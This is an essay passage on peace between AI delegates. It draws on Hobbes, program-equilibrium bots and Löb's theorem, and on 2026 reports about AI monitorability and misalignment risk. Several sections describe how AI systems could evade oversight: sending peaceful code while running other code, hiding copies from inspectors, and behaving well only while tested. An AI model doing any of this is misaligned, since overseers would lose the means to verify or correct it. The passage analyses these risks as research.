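The simplest peaceful program waits if the other program's code is identical to its own, and otherwise strikes. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues call it CliqueBot in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) and trace the idea to work from the 1980s. The table shows what a principal gets under the earlier prisoner's dilemma payoffs (5 for striking alone, 4 if both wait, 1 if both strike, and 0 for waiting alone).

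| Principal's program | Other program is CliqueBot | Other program always strikes | Other program always waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Always strikes | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Always waits | 0 | 0 | 4 |

If both principals submit CliqueBot, each gets 4. If one of them switches to a program that always strikes, the other's CliqueBot reads the new code and strikes too, so the principal who switched gets 1 instead of 4. He could get 5, the payoff that makes attack tempting in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, only against a program that waits regardless of the code it reads.

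CliqueBot also solves Hobbes's problem of who performs first. A principal who submits it gets a payoff of 1 against a program that always strikes, the same as if he had submitted that program himself, so he risks nothing by being the first to adopt it. Peace is not certain, because two programs that always strike are also in equilibrium. The argument also assumes that neither program can strike before the other has finished reading it.

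But CliqueBot attacks everyone else, however harmless. Andrew Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one copy's code would make the two copies fight, even though the comment has no effect on what the program does. Barasz and colleagues warn of "an all-out war between incompatible cliques". Delegates from different companies would be in different cliques. Even two delegates from the same company would not match exactly, since each would have its own principal's instructions.

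### Programs that look for a proof

Barasz and colleagues study a more flexible program called FairBot. It waits if it can prove that the other program will wait for it, and otherwise strikes. If the proofs are sound, nobody can exploit it. But it isn't obvious whether two FairBots will both wait or both strike, since each one's choice depends on the other's and either outcome seems consistent.

A result in logic called Löb's theorem settles the matter. It concerns formal systems, which are sets of axioms and rules for proving statements. If a system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", it can also prove the statement itself. Take the statement "both FairBots wait":

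1. If the statement were provable, each FairBot could find a proof that the other would wait.
2. Each would then wait, because that is how its code works, and the statement would be true.
3. The system can follow steps 1 and 2, so it can prove "if the statement is provable, then it is true".
4. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove the statement.
5. Each FairBot finds the proof and waits.

Two FairBots can do this even if different people wrote them in different programming languages. Critch extended the result to programs that search only for proofs of limited length, as any real program must.

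A program could also predict another by running it, but two programs that did this would simulate each other forever. One solution is for each program to wait without running the other with a small probability, say 5%, and otherwise to run the other and copy its choice. When two such programs meet, the chain of simulations ends after an average of 20 steps, always with a program that waits, so both wait. A principal who switched to a program that always strikes would get 1.2 on average instead of 4. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) shows that this kind of program can also cooperate with one that looks for proofs. However, the program leaves its principal defenceless against an aggressor 5% of the time, which is a lot if an attack is fatal.

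Barasz and colleagues prefer PrudentBot to FairBot, because FairBot waits even for a program that would wait for anyone, when in a prisoner's dilemma it could get more by striking. PrudentBot waits only if it can prove that the other program will wait for it and would strike a program that always strikes. It keeps the peace with copies of itself and with FairBot, but strikes programs that always wait. Delegates built this way could live in peace with each other and attack anyone who could not fight back. In an assurance game they would have no reason to attack a harmless neighbour, because they would do better by leaving him alone.

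It is also unclear how well these results extend beyond two programs. Barasz and colleagues note that it is harder to imagine three programs agreeing on how to divide a prize that they get only if a majority agrees. Any two could split it between themselves, but the third could then offer one of them a better deal. Among billions of delegates, reading each other's code might help some of them form alliances against the rest.

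### What the code would not show

Barasz and colleagues call the perfectly reliable exchange of source code one of the most artificial parts of their setup. A delegate that wanted to attack could send its rival the code of a peaceful program and run a different one. Some processors can sign a statement of which program they have loaded, using a secret key that the manufacturer built in. Others can then check which program is loaded without trusting the processor's owner, but they have to trust the manufacturer and hope that nobody has stolen the key.

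Inspecting one copy of a delegate, even an honest one, doesn't show what other copies are doing. A delegate could open one machine for inspection while preparing an attack on another, or its principal could hire a second agent. Hobbes thought that in the state of nature people discover who is stronger only by fighting. Delegates would have the same difficulty judging one another's strength when computing power is hidden.

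Inspections don't have to be perfect to prevent a first strike, though. Suppose that one delegate in five is secretly preparing an attack. In the earlier survival example, a party does better to strike if the chance of an attack is above one in seven, or about 14%, so without an inspection it would strike. An inspection that exposed 80% of the attackers, and never accused anyone falsely, would reduce the risk from a delegate that passed to just under 5%, and the party would wait. If the inspection exposed only 20% of them, the risk would still be about 17%, and the party would strike even delegates that had passed.

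Peaceful delegates also have reasons to refuse inspection. Fearon gives the example of Japan before its 1904 war with Russia. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win and refused to compromise, while Japan's chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan might have avoided the war by explaining why it was stronger than it looked. But the Russians had no reason to believe a claim without evidence, and revealing the plan of attack could have ruined it. A delegate that showed its code would likewise reveal its flaws, and perhaps its principal's secrets, which could invite an attack, as openness could in the arms-race experiment.

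Zero-knowledge proofs offer a partial answer. They let one party prove that a statement about some data is true without revealing the data. A delegate might use one to prove that it was running an approved program while keeping its instructions private, though somebody would still have to decide which programs to approve.

Verification is hardest for systems that learn. A language model's behavior depends on billions of numbers set during training, so its code reveals little about what it will do. Nobody can yet read a model's aims from those numbers, so a FairBot would have nothing to base its proof on. Developers could instead put a small, simple program between each delegate and the outside world, and let these programs check each other. Hyland-Wood and colleagues similarly limited their town's rules to conditions that a program can always check. But, as in that town, such programs would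 not stop delegates from lying, and a hidden copy of a delegate could bypass them.

### How well people can read AI systems now

Developers cannot read a model's aims directly, so they look for indirect evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assesses the risk that its models are misaligned, meaning they have aims their developer did not intend. Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that the models have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. It bases this on its experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the way it trained the current models, and tests of how they behave. It thinks each kind of evidence alone justifies calling such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they justify more confidence, as long as they would not all mislead for the same reason.

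METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed this part of Anthropic's assessment in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk of catastrophe was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They thought the evidence was "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. People can tolerate not knowing what a weak system wants, but a society of superintelligent delegates could not rely on weakness to keep the risk low.

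An aggressor that recognised a test would also have every reason to behave well until it was over. Passing would therefore be weak evidence of its intentions, like passing the inspection that exposes only 20% of attackers. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in a test of its alignment, though this does not prove that the suspicion made it behave better. Anthropic lists the possibility that its models recognise tests more often than it believes among the limitations of its own assessment.

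Developers also watch models while they work, often by having one AI system review another's actions and written reasoning. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's finding, that many of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected. A developer can also see far more of its own model than an outsider can. A delegate judging a rival would probably see only the rival's public actions, unless the rival's developer gave the delegate more access.

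Superintelligent delegates might be much better than people at detecting one another's intentions, but they might also be much better at hiding their own. Nobody knows which ability would grow faster. As of December 2026, people cannot reliably establish the intentions of the most capable AI systems, even systems they built themselves and can run as often as they like. Premise 4 therefore holds for AI systems today, though for a different reason than the one Hobbes gave.

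### Contract and property rights for AI systems

The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose a solution that does not depend on knowing an AI's intentions. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), they model humanity and misaligned AI systems as players in a prisoner's dilemma, where attacking means permanently disempowering or destroying the other side. They argue that people should let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue those who wrong them, as the law already lets companies do. Humans and AI systems could then make many small trades over a long time, and both would lose that trade if they went to war. Salib and Goldstein think a right not to be harmed, like those some animals have, would do little for human safety.

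Trade could help, as the earlier payoffs show. If it adds 2 to the value of peace for each side, peace is worth 6 instead of 4, and neither side gains by striking a peaceful neighbour for 5. But fear can still be a reason to strike. The game is now an assurance game, in which each side should strike if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to. If trade added 4 instead of 2, that threshold would rise to 75%, so each side could tolerate more suspicion before striking became the better choice.

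Hobbes's own theory allows for contracts with AI systems. He thought people could not make covenants with animals because animals don't understand speech and cannot accept a promise, but a language model can do both. He would object that a contract needs a court backed by force. If an AI system could defeat the police, it would obey a judgment only while it valued future trade more than what it could gain by disobeying. The same goes for people, who could vote to take away the AI systems' property once they no longer needed the systems. So for parties too strong for the courts to compel, the proposal depends on each side continuing to need the other, much as Hobbes's reply to the Foole does. That becomes less likely if AI systems learn to do everything that people can do for them.

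Salib and Goldstein are concerned with AI systems that have goals of their own. A loyal delegate would already have most of these rights through its principal, who can own property, sign contracts and go to court. Giving the delegate its own property would give it something to lose and its victims something to claim. But property would also give the delegate interests that might conflict with its principal's, so the principal would have to worry about his own delegate as well as everyone else's.

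### Whether a trusted verifier would be a sovereign

Most of these solutions rely on a third party. Someone has to make the processors that verify a delegate's code, approve the programs, carry out the inspections or run the courts. A court is part of a common power because it needs police to enforce its judgments. An inspector is different because he only gathers information. If two peaceful delegates fear each other but both trust him, his word that neither is preparing an attack can be enough to keep them from fighting, without anyone having to punish them.

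In chapter 15 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes advises people who disagree to submit to an arbitrator. If they disagree about the facts, the arbitrator should believe a third witness, or a third and a fourth. Hobbes says nobody should accept an arbitrator who stands to gain if one side wins, because that gain is an unavoidable bribe and no one can be obliged to trust a person who has taken it.

Today's inspectors are far from this ideal, as METR's work shows. Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of its assessment, and Anthropic had the right to veto their review or remove any part of it. It removed nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions. The terms were better for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. METR saw much non-public data, and although Anthropic could still remove confidential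 information, METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended on that information. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but thought that Anthropic's models might already have crossed one of the company's own early-warning thresholds.

Even with permission to inspect delegates, an inspector would have to search for hidden copies in places whose existence the owners denied, and deal with delegates that refused inspection. The inspector might not need an army, because the other delegates could treat a refusal as a sign of hostility and stop trading with whoever refused. But a boycott would not deter a delegate that thought it could win a war, so somebody would have to use force to stop it.

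An inspector who knew every delegate's flaws would also be dangerous, because he could destroy any of them or sell the knowledge to their enemies. A manufacturer whose processors certified everyone's code might be able to approve a false copy or switch the processors off. It would then hold the coercive power that Hobbes called the sword, even if no one had meant to give it that power. Delegates could reduce this danger by using several inspectors with competing interests, or a record that every party checks for itself, as in the CoordX town. They would then not have to trust any single inspector, but they would still need a way to act together against a delegate that failed the inspection.
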